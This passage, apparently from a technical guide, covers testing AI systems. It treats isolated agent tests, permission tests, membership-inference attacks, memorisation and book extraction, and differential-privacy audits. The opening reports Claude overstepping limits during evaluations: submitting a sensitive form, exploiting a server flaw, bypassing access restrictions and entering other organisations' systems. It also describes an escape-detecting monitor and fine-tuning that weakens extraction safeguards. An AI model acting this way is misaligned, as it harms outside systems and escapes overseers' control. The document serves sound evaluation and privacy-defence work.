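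A test that gives a model working tools can do real damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

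No outside attacker caused these unintended actions by the model, but a prompt-injection test carries a greater risk of the same kind because the tester is deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. If the email assistant follows a planted instruction during a test on the live mail system, it will send a real contract to a stranger.

Telling the model that it is in a simulation does not isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. To find such cases afterwards, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that also had internet access, then widened the search to about 481 million.

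A company can isolate the test and still largely follow OWASP's advice to test the system as it runs in production. It keeps the production software and permission settings but replaces everything the system connects to. The test mailboxes contain invented people and contracts, and the mail server records outgoing messages without delivering them. The network blocks all other traffic. Before starting, the tester should run a script that tries to reach an outside address and confirm that the attempt fails. A monitor can provide a second barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

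### Testing permissions like ordinary software

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They started with a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), they controlled engineers' computers for months and used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems that held customers' funds. The withdrawals lasted nearly four hours.

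An attacker who controls an engineer's computer can give an AI tool orders as if they were the engineer, without hiding instructions in an email. A tool that resists every prompt injection may still follow those orders. A company therefore also has to find out what its AI tool could do if an attacker controlled every request it received. That depends on the tool's permissions, which ordinary code enforces.

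OWASP recommends testing such code without the language model, by sending requests straight to the part of the system that grants or refuses them. For the rule that the email assistant may write only to approved addresses, the tests might include:

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Message to an approved address | Send |
| Message to an unapproved address | Block |
| Approved main recipient, unapproved address in blind copy | Block |
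| Address that differs from an approved one by a single letter | Block |
| Approved mailing list with an unapproved member | Block |
| Calendar invitation with an attachment, to an unapproved address | Block |

Every row has a known correct answer, which testers lack for most of the model's behaviour. The code should give the same result every time, so one run of each row is normally enough. The results remain valid when the supplier releases a new model, unless someone has changed the code or the list of addresses. OWASP does not count a rule as an enforced control if it exists only in the standing instructions.

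The tester can check read access the same way, by querying the document search directly with different employees' credentials and confirming that each employee gets only the files they may open. If the search returns a salary file to someone without permission, the system fails the test, even if the model does not reveal the file's contents.

Permission tests can fail to reveal that a needed rule was never written, and permissions cannot prevent the misuse of actions they allow. The assistant might send a confidential contract to the wrong approved customer, or give the employee a false summary of an invoice. The company still needs the statistical tests for these cases. Strict limits also make the assistant less useful, since it cannot answer a new customer whose address is not yet on the list. The company could let employees approve such messages one at a time, but people who see dozens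 of requests a day may begin to approve them without reading. OWASP recommends testing whether urgent wording or a long run of requests leads people to approve a bad one.

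## Tests of whether a record was in the training data

File permissions do not control what a model has already learned from its training data. A model can reveal something about a record without repeating it. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls it the most general form of data leakage, because an attacker who can reconstruct a record has learned far more than that it was used in training.

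### The membership game

Researchers define the test as a game, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give the version that most later work uses. For the hospital model, one round would go like this:

1. The hospital trains the model on a random part of its records and keeps the rest aside.
2. A coin toss decides whether the tester receives a record from the training data (a member) or from the rest (a non-member).
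3. The tester sees the whole record, including the patient's outcome, queries the model and guesses which kind it is.

Records were assigned to training at random, so those used in training do not differ systematically from those left out. A tester who identifies the training records reliably better than a coin toss would must be getting the information from the model. The hospital should split its records by patient rather than by admission. Otherwise, a "non-member" record may belong to someone whose other admissions were in the training data.

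### When membership is harmful

The attacker in these tests already has the record, so the harm comes only from learning that it was in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV. If an insurer has a customer's routine blood results and finds that they were in the training data, it learns that the customer has HIV. The Alan Turing Institute's *Membership Inference Attack Testing* gives similar examples, including a genomics model that might reveal whose genetic data researchers used.

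The hypothetical hospital model's training data covers all kinds of inpatients, so learning that a patient's record is in it would reveal little more than that the patient stayed in a hospital. Anyone holding the patient's inpatient readings already knows that. The test is still a useful warning, because if an attack can identify members, the model has retained something specific to individual patients, and other attacks may be able to extract more.

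### Why average accuracy misleads

Training lowers the loss, or error, on the training records, so the simplest attack classifies a record as a member of the training data if its loss is below a threshold. Against an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, this attack was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. Its overall accuracy was higher because it could identify non-members, which often had a very high loss.

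An attack can also be dangerous with an accuracy close to 50%. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of members, and a false positive rate of 0.01%, meaning that it flags one non-member in 10,000. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, it names 100 members and makes one false accusation. It also misses 9,900 members, so its accuracy is

(100 + 9,999) / 20,000 = 50.5%.

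A gate that required attack accuracy below 55% would pass this model, although an attacker could identify 100 people in the training data almost without error. AUROC has a similar weakness because it averages over all false positive rates, including rates too high for any claim of membership to be believable.

As with the hospital's alarms, a larger share of the people flagged are flagged wrongly when true members are rarer. If the same attacker tests a million people, of whom 10,000 are members, the attack still correctly flags 100 members but now wrongly flags 99 non-members.

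### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, known as LiRA, allows for the fact that some records are easier to predict than others. It works as follows:

1. Train many reference models the same way as the candidate, each on a different random half of the available records. Each record is then in the training data of about half the models.
2. For the record being tested, find the probability *p* that each reference model gives to the correct outcome, and convert it to *v* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, so that the values roughly follow a bell curve.
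3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Calculate *v* for the candidate model and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.
5. Flag the record as a member if this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold.

In this invented example, every curve has a standard deviation of 1:

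| | Patient A, unusual | Patient B, typical |
|---|---|---|
| Mean *v* with the record | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean *v* without the record | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Candidate's *v* | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Candidate's probability for the correct outcome | 97% | 99% |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.1 |

The loss attack would rank patient B's record as more likely than patient A's to have been in the training data, because the candidate predicts B's outcome better. But any model predicts B's outcome well, even without training on B's record, while a model is unlikely to be so confident about A's outcome unless it was trained on A's record.

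On CIFAR-10, LiRA's accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 59.4% for the loss attack. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training records, while the loss attack identified almost none.

Training the reference models takes the most computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 at about six minutes each, or roughly 26 hours on one machine. The same models can be used to test every record, and the gains diminished beyond 64 models. An outside attacker who learns of a new target has to train new models that include it, or use a variant of the test that needs only models trained without it. That variant found 7.1% of members instead of 8.4%. The hospital avoids this problem because it knows all the records beforehand.

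### A cheaper attack

Few owners can train 256 copies of a large model for every release. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, propose an attack called RMIA that needs far fewer. It compares the tested record *x* with many other records *z* from the same population:

score(*x*) = share of records *z* for which [*p*(*x*)/*p̄*(*x*)] ÷ [*p*(*z*)/*p̄*(*z*)] ≥ γ.

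Here *p* is the candidate's probability for the correct outcome, *p̄* is the average probability from the reference models, and γ is a number of at least 1 that the tester chooses. Suppose the candidate gives a patient's correct outcome a probability of 90% and the reference models average 60%, a ratio of 1.5. If only one comparison patient in 200 has a higher ratio, the score with γ = 1 is 99.5%. Flagging every score above 99% should produce a false positive rate of about 1%.

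RMIA needs few reference models because it estimates only an average for each record, while LiRA has to estimate whole curves. Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The table gives the better of LiRA's two variants, and the times assume six minutes per model:

| Reference models | Training time | Members found by RMIA | Members found by LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
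| 1 | 6 minutes | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 12 minutes | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 24 minutes | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 254 | 25 hours | 4.3% | 3.4% |

RMIA found about two thirds as many members with four models as with 254. Researchers disagree about which attack is stronger when many models are available. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which LiRA found substantially more members than RMIA at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The hospital could run RMIA on every candidate and add LiRA for major releases, or whenever revealing membership would itself be harmful.

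### What the gate should measure

The gate should limit the true positive rate at a low false positive rate fixed in advance. The number of non-members available determines how low that false positive rate can be. With 10,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means ten false flags, and the 95% interval for the actual false positive rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A rate of 0.001% is too low to measure with 10,000 non-members because it would produce only 0.1 false flags on average.

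If a model revealed nothing about which records it was trained on, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% would also have a true positive rate of 0.1%. The Alan Turing Institute warns that results vary too much between models and datasets to set a universal limit. A hospital might accept a true positive rate of 1% for a model trained on all inpatients, but require a much lower rate for one trained only on patients with HIV. Training with differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how far the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate.

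Even this measure is an average over members, so it can hide members who are much more exposed than others. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to a training set and found that their presence was easier to detect than that of ordinary images, especially when they were mislabeled. In a hospital, the exposed patients may be those with rare diseases or wrongly recorded outcomes. The report to the gate should also show how risk varies between records. One simple score is the distance between the means of the two bell curves, divided by the sum of their standard deviations. This score is 1.0 for patient A and 0.1 for patient B.

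However, a list of exposed patients from a single test is not reliable. Jebreel and colleagues ran LiRA 12 times on CIFAR-10 with the same settings but different random seeds, at a target false positive rate of 0.001%. Together, the runs flagged 4,833 images, but only 367 appeared in all 12. The ranking of images by exposure was more stable. The hospital should therefore average the ranking over several runs and look at which kinds of patient come near the top, without assuming that everyone else is safe.

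In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that these attacks often wrongly flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. If several patients have the same rare disease, an attack may show that the model has memorised something about the group without showing whose record it was trained on.

If a candidate fails, better training may be enough to fix it. Jebreel and colleagues reduced overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training records much better than new ones. They varied the training images more and used other standard techniques, and in a third version they also started from a model already trained on other images:

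| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on new images | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| Less overfitting, pre-trained start | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The ratio of the two losses takes almost no extra computing, so a team can check it after every training run and reject a model with a very high ratio before running an attack. A low ratio is weaker evidence, because it is another average and can hide a few badly exposed patients.

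### Language-model tests that measured the wrong difference

Testing a language model is harder when nobody outside the developer knows what was in its training data. Researchers tried to get around this by guessing which records were included. For the WikiMIA benchmark, they counted Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members of the training data and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Published attacks seemed to work well on such collections.

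*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that these results were not evidence of membership inference. Its "blind" attacks look only at the text and never query the model. On WikiMIA, a classifier that counted words found 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack found 43.2%. Checking only whether the text mentioned a date in 2023 or later found 52.3%. Blind attacks beat the best reported result on all eight collections tested. The published attacks may have detected some membership, but this cannot be determined from their results on these benchmarks.

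Matching members and non-members by publication date did not make them indistinguishable. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a collection of old books that Meeus and others had earlier matched this way. A classifier based on word counts still separated members from non-members almost perfectly, because Project Gutenberg, which supplied the books, had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. With the first and last tenth of each book removed, the classifier's AUROC was still 0.89.

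The hospital could easily make the same mistake. Testing accuracy on later admissions, as in the Toronto study, is good practice, but later patients should not serve as the non-members in a privacy test. If a laboratory changed its units in 2019, an attack could distinguish training patients from later ones by the units alone, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that its model reveals who was in the training data. For the privacy test, it needs a second held-out set, drawn at random from the same years as the training data.

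The remedy for language models is also to randomise, preferably before training. The developer can remove duplicates from the whole collection and then split it at random. This order avoids a problem found by Meeus and colleagues, who showed that removing only the non-members that overlapped heavily with the training text made the remaining ones unusual, so a word counter could recognise them again. For somebody who wants to prove that a supplier used their data, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) recommends choosing a made-up record at random from a set of candidates and publishing only that one, so that the unpublished candidates provide a fair comparison.

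*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses existing models to get a random split between members and non-members of the training data. Some developers publish the shuffled order of their training data along with copies of the model saved during training. Text used before a copy was saved is a member for that copy, and text used only afterward is not. Blind attacks did no better than chance on this split, and neither did any of six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The published attacks had AUROCs from 0.487 to 0.513, with an uncertainty of about 0.025 either way, so a small leak is possible. An average could also miss a few exposed documents. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a newer benchmark that also controls for confounders.

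### Stronger attacks on language models

The attacks that failed on this split did not use reference models, because training even one large language model is expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether stronger attacks would succeed. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on random subsets of web text, and attacked them using LiRA with 128 reference models.

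LiRA did only slightly better than chance when models were trained on each text once, as is typical. The highest AUROC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and the largest model's was 0.553. Repetition increased the risk. Over ten passes through the same text, the AUROC for a model with 140 million weights rose from 0.573 to 0.797. The effect was less clear on the measure recommended for a gate, the share of members found at very low false positive rates, which sometimes fell with more repetition.

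The membership guess for many individual texts was again unstable and could change with the random seed. Membership was also a poor guide to whether a model would reproduce a text. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely members, 713 were members, but reproducing even the most exposed of these with 90% probability would take more than 230,000 attempts. A model can therefore fail a membership test without readily reproducing its training data, so reproduction needs a separate test before promotion.

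Fine-tuned models can leak much more, since they may be trained several times on a small set of private documents. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. By comparing each model with its version from before fine-tuning, they reached average AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.94 on two models, using only three model runs per text. Without the earlier version, the averages fell to 0.61 and 0.64.

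The company with the email assistant cannot run a proper membership test on the supplier's original training data, because it does not know what that data contained. If it fine-tunes the model on its own emails, it can run a proper test on the fine-tuning data. It should set aside a random share of the emails before training and use the supplier's original model as a reference. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning also gives testers as many correctly labelled members as they like, so they can train an attack instead of designing one by hand.

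### Whether the tester knows too much

LiRA assumes that the attacker knows how the owner trained the model, has plenty of similar data and can train hundreds of reference models. A real attacker may have none of these advantages. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) treats an attacker who has one model and cannot train others as the most realistic case. If the test assumes knowledge that no attacker has, the hospital may reject a useful model because of a leak that nobody could exploit.

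LiRA can still work without some of this knowledge. Carlini and colleagues found that it worked just as well when the reference models' data had no records in common with the candidate's. Using the wrong type of neural network for the reference models lowered the true positive rate against one published model only from 5% to 4%. Training them on data from a different source weakened the attack more.

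A tester can set the threshold using the candidate model's own members and non-members, but an attacker has to estimate it from reference models. Jebreel and colleagues measured the difference this makes on the CIFAR-10 model with less overfitting, assuming that one record in 100 was a member. With the tester's threshold, every record identified as a member had been in the training data. With thresholds estimated from reference models, an average of 67% had been, and the figure varied widely between models. An attacker using estimated thresholds could not be sure about any one person, but a list of patients with HIV could still do harm if only two-thirds of the names were correct.

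The stronger test is the better choice for a promotion gate because the hospital cannot take back a copied model file, and an attacker may later obtain better data or a better method. For example, within two years of LiRA's publication, RMIA made attacks with only a few reference models much more effective. Even LiRA's result is therefore only an estimate of the worst case, and a new attack may exceed it.

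The harm from being too cautious depends on the remedy. If reducing overfitting is enough, the hospital loses little by acting on a pessimistic result, because the model may become more accurate as well as more private. If the only remaining remedy would make the model miss more deteriorating patients, the hospital should also run the test with an attacker's knowledge before deciding, so that it can weigh a realistic estimate of the privacy risk against the harm to patients.

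## Tests for memorised text, and guarantees from differential privacy

Someone who infers that a record was in the training data must already have the record. Memorisation can do more harm, because a model that has memorised a record may reproduce it for someone who has never seen it.

If the email assistant reveals a colleague's salary, the figure may come from the model's weights, the standing instructions or a file the assistant opened. The company can correct a file's permissions or delete a line from the instructions within minutes, but it has to retrain or replace the model to remove the salary from the weights. To find the source, the tester can disconnect the document store, remove the standing instructions and ask again. If the model still gives the right figure more often than guessing would, it has probably memorised the salary. The rest of this section is about the weights.

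### Canary records and exposure

A canary record is a made-up record that a tester adds to the training data to measure memorisation. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, describe the test:

1. Choose a format with a blank, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Fill the blank at random and add the sentence to the training data. Use several canaries and repeat some more often than others.
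3. Train a test model with exactly the same settings as the final model.
4. Calculate how likely the test model is to produce the canary and each of the other possible sentences, and rank them all from most to least likely.
5. Calculate the exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary).

A nine-digit canary has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. A canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30 bits, and one ranked 1,000th has about 20. If the model had memorised nothing, the rank would be random, and half of all canaries would have an exposure below 1. In one experiment, the canary 281265017 ranked first. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit.

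The test compares probabilities, so it can detect memorisation even when it is too weak for the model to produce the secret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) notes this for fine-tuned language models. Exposures are comparable only when the number of possible secrets is the same. For example, a fully memorised four-digit code has an exposure of only 13.3 bits, because there are only 10,000 possible codes.

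Ranking a billion candidates takes a lot of computing, so testers can compare the canary with a random sample. If the canary beats all of 1,000 random candidates, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of all candidates would beat it, which means its exposure is at least 8.4 bits. To estimate higher values, Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolated.

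They also tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, whose model was trained on the emails of millions of users. The researchers inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times into about a billion training sequences. The canaries inserted least often showed no sign of memorisation. Even after 10,000 insertions the exposure was only 10, which ranks the canary in about the top 0.1% of possible phrases but far from first. By contrast, a translation model trained on just 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary after four insertions. An owner therefore cannot rely on a reassuring result from a model trained on far more data.

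Reducing overfitting helped against membership attacks, but it may not be enough to prevent memorisation. Carlini and colleagues found that models memorised canaries long before they began to overfit, and that two standard remedies for overfitting did not stop them from memorising. However, two models with almost the same accuracy could differ greatly in exposure, so a team can sometimes find safer training settings with little loss of accuracy.

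The company can add canaries to its own fine-tuning emails but not to the supplier's original training data. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies the test beyond text, to models that predict people's movements. The test suits the hospital model less well, because that model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. If the tester invents a patient and chooses the outcome by coin toss, there are only two possible secrets, so the exposure cannot exceed 1 bit. The hospital needs many invented patients, as in the privacy audits described below.

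### Extraction rates

An extraction test measures how much real training text a model reproduces. In the usual version, the tester takes a 100-token passage of training text, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The extraction rate is the share of passages the model completes exactly.

Many tests make one attempt per text and have the model choose the most likely token every time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) recommends calculating the probability that the model reproduces the text instead, because users can ask repeatedly and models usually choose tokens partly at random. Suppose a model gives 49 of a passage's 50 correct tokens a probability of 99% each, but gives the remaining one 40% and a wrong alternative 45%. The model never reproduces the passage if it always chooses the most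 likely token, but it does so about 24% of the time (0.99⁴⁹ × 0.4) if it chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities. Eleven attempts then give a 95% chance of at least one copy. A passage with a 0.1% probability of being reproduced needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that the rate also rises with the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of copies of a text in the training data and of the prompt's length. According to a survey, *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the rate, or about 6 points per doubling. Removing duplicates helps but cannot fully prevent memorisation, since a few copies can be enough. The company should look especially for duplicates in its email threads, because if twenty people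 reply to a message and each reply quotes it, the fine-tuning data contains 21 copies.

Some matches are not memorisation at all. A model may complete a common phrase because it is predictable, or copy words that were in the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore ran the same test on text that the model could not have memorised. They used Wikipedia passages from before and after the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public:

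| Length of continuation | Reproduced, training text | Reproduced, later text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10 tokens, the false matches amount to about a quarter of the apparent extractions. For 50 tokens, the single match in the later text came from material the model had seen in training. The objection to membership tests that split texts by date also applies to this comparison. If articles from 2024 are harder to predict for reasons other than their absence from the training data, the true share of false matches for 10 tokens is higher than a quarter. A company that fine-tunes its own model can avoid this problem by using the random share of emails it set aside for the membership test.

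An extraction test can miss text that the model has memorised, because a different prompt might be needed to extract it. The gate's record should therefore include the prompt length, the number of attempts and the length of match required.

### Books extracted from language models

Average extraction rates can hide works that a model has memorised almost entirely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the book collection in its training data. But 91% of the first Harry Potter novel lay in passages that the model reproduced with a probability of at least 1%, and 43% in passages that it reproduced at least half the time. Only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, met the 1% threshold.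 Longer prompts, of up to 800 tokens, revealed more memorised text, though with diminishing gains. On a novel published after the training cutoff, the model reproduced only the copyright notice at every prompt length tested.

Production models have safeguards against reproducing books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these models in August and September 2025. In the most successful run on each, they recovered 95.8% of one Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking, and most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. The researchers reported their findings to the companies in September 2025 and found in December that their method still worked on some of the models.

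Fine-tuning can weaken these safeguards. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that three fine-tuned production models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, the longest match from GPT-4o was 26 words. Cooper, who also worked on the Llama study and the study of four production models, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that the headline percentages are invalid because they count any match of five words, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts may also have given away some of the wording. Cooper still accepts the long passages as genuine.

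The breakdown by Liu and colleagues supports much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 6% in runs of 50 or more. For *Coraline*, however, runs of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 69% of the text. The typical result is much weaker than the headline result, but the worst case is serious even by the stricter standard. If the company fine-tunes a supplier's model, it should repeat the extraction test afterwards rather than rely on the supplier's result.

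A model can memorise text that is impractical to extract. In the 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any passage in a comparable later novel, which is evidence of memorisation, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The gate can limit how much text is likely to be extracted within the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. If the weights are public or might be stolen, the amount that shows evidence of memorisation matters too, because better methods may recover more of it later.

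Famous novels are an extreme case because the internet contains many copies of them. A model is much less likely to reproduce word for word a confidential letter that appears once in its training data, although the translation model shows that very few copies can be enough when the dataset is small.

### Differential privacy

Canaries and extraction tests look for leaks after training, while differential privacy limits them beforehand. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. It is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if

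Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every pair of datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible trained models. The roles of *D* and *D*′ can be swapped.

Suppose *S* is the set of models that would reveal a certain patient's diagnosis. If training without this patient produces such a model once in a million runs, then with ε at 1 and a negligible δ, training with the patient can produce one at most about 2.7 (e¹) times in a million. The parameter δ is added to this maximum probability, so it should be tiny.

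The usual method of private training changes how the model learns from each batch of records:

1. Select a batch of records at random.
2. For each record separately, calculate the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that record.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length *C* to that length. No single record can then move the weights very far.
4. Add the gradients together, then add bell-curve noise in proportion to *C*.
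5. Update the weights using this noisy total, and repeat with a new batch.

The noise hides whether any one record contributed. Software adds up the privacy loss over all the steps and reports the final ε and δ.

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals because a person's data was included, but it does not prevent conclusions that could be drawn without that data. If a hospital model shows that a certain pattern of blood results usually precedes a crisis, anyone can apply that finding to a patient who was never in the records.

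### How to read an epsilon

NIST explains that a software vendor may promise that nobody can identify a person in a database, and that a lack of standards makes such promises hard to judge. Its guidance on judging them is Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais describe an ε of 1 or less as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, but Near and Darais warn that the higher values in this range do not always give meaningful privacy. They describe the choice of ε as an open research question.

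An ε means little without the unit of privacy, which is the amount of data the guarantee covers. If the hospital's guarantee is ε = 1 per admission, a patient with five admissions has a weaker guarantee of ε = 5. The hospital should therefore define the unit as all of a patient's records. Guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if their units or values of δ differ.

Privacy losses accumulate when an owner uses the same data again. Near and Darais give the example of ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each, which together have an ε of at most 1. If the hospital retrains every month on largely the same patients with ε = 1 each time, the limit after a year is 12 for anyone who can compare all the versions. More careful accounting can give a lower total. The gate should therefore check the cumulative ε as well as the candidate's own. It should also cover how the hospital stores its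 data, because differential privacy doesn't protect patients if someone steals the raw records.

### What private training costs

*VaultGemma* (2025) gives a detailed account of the cost for a language model. Google trained this model, which has a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start, at ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table compares its scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy:

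| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. A later study, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), scored the factual accuracy of the models' writing. VaultGemma averaged 39.5% on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma uses the training data and design of the older Gemma 2 series, so differential privacy is not the only cause of its gap with Gemma 3.

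In return, the researchers detected no memorisation in about a million samples of training text, using 50-token prompts and continuations. All earlier Gemma models showed detectable memorisation, though less with each generation.

VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For text that appears in seven sequences, the limit rises to about ε = 14. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, the formal guarantee provides almost no assurance for such text, and the memorisation test is better evidence.

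Private training may reduce the performance of a hospital's model more than it did for Google's VaultGemma. VaultGemma averaged the noise over batches of about 518,000 sequences. With batches of 1,000 patients, the same noise would be about 500 times as large relative to the average gradient. Near and Darais also warn that private training can magnify bias. The hospital should recheck the model's error for each group of patients afterwards, because noise can easily prevent the model from learning from a few people with a rare disease.

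### Auditing a privacy claim

According to *UniAud* (2025), an error in how differentially private training software selects batches, limits gradients or adds noise can make the real privacy risk higher than the stated one. Privacy audits test for such errors by attacking the trained models.

In the original form of audit, the tester trains the model many times, with a chosen record in half the runs and without it in the other half. A membership attack then judges each model. Take *S* in the definition to be the set of models for which the attack says that the record was present. The first probability is then the attack's true positive rate (TPR) and the second its false positive rate (FPR), so

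TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which gives ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If the attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(100), or about 4.6. Sampling error reduces this lower bound. Suppose the tester trained 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without, and the attack flagged 100 of the first group and one of the second. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 8.2% and the false positive rate as high as 0.56%, so the tester can conclude only that ε is at least 2.7. With 10,000 models in each group and the same rates, this lower bound would be 3.9.

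Few owners can train thousands of models. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) replaces the many runs with many canaries in one run. The tester tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once and scores every canary. The tester then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

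With ε-differential privacy and δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the true success rate is at least 83.6% at 95% confidence, so ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164), or about 1.6. The number of guesses limits how high a lower bound on ε the audit can establish. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 3.5, and showing that it is at least 8 would take about 9,000 guesses without a mistake.

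One-run audits need less compute but often give weaker bounds, partly because the canaries affect one another during training. Researchers have since improved them. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a method that puts canaries into groups, includes one from each group in training and has the tester guess which. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) covers canary design and notes that a different statistical analysis of the same guesses can give a tighter bound. An auditor who can watch and alter the gradients during training can run stronger tests than one who sees only the finished model.

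*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a way to audit a model that a supplier has already trained, without any new training. It compares known training records with other records and corrects for differences between the two groups, so the reliability of the result depends on that correction. The researchers liken the method to an observational study in medicine, as opposed to a randomised trial.

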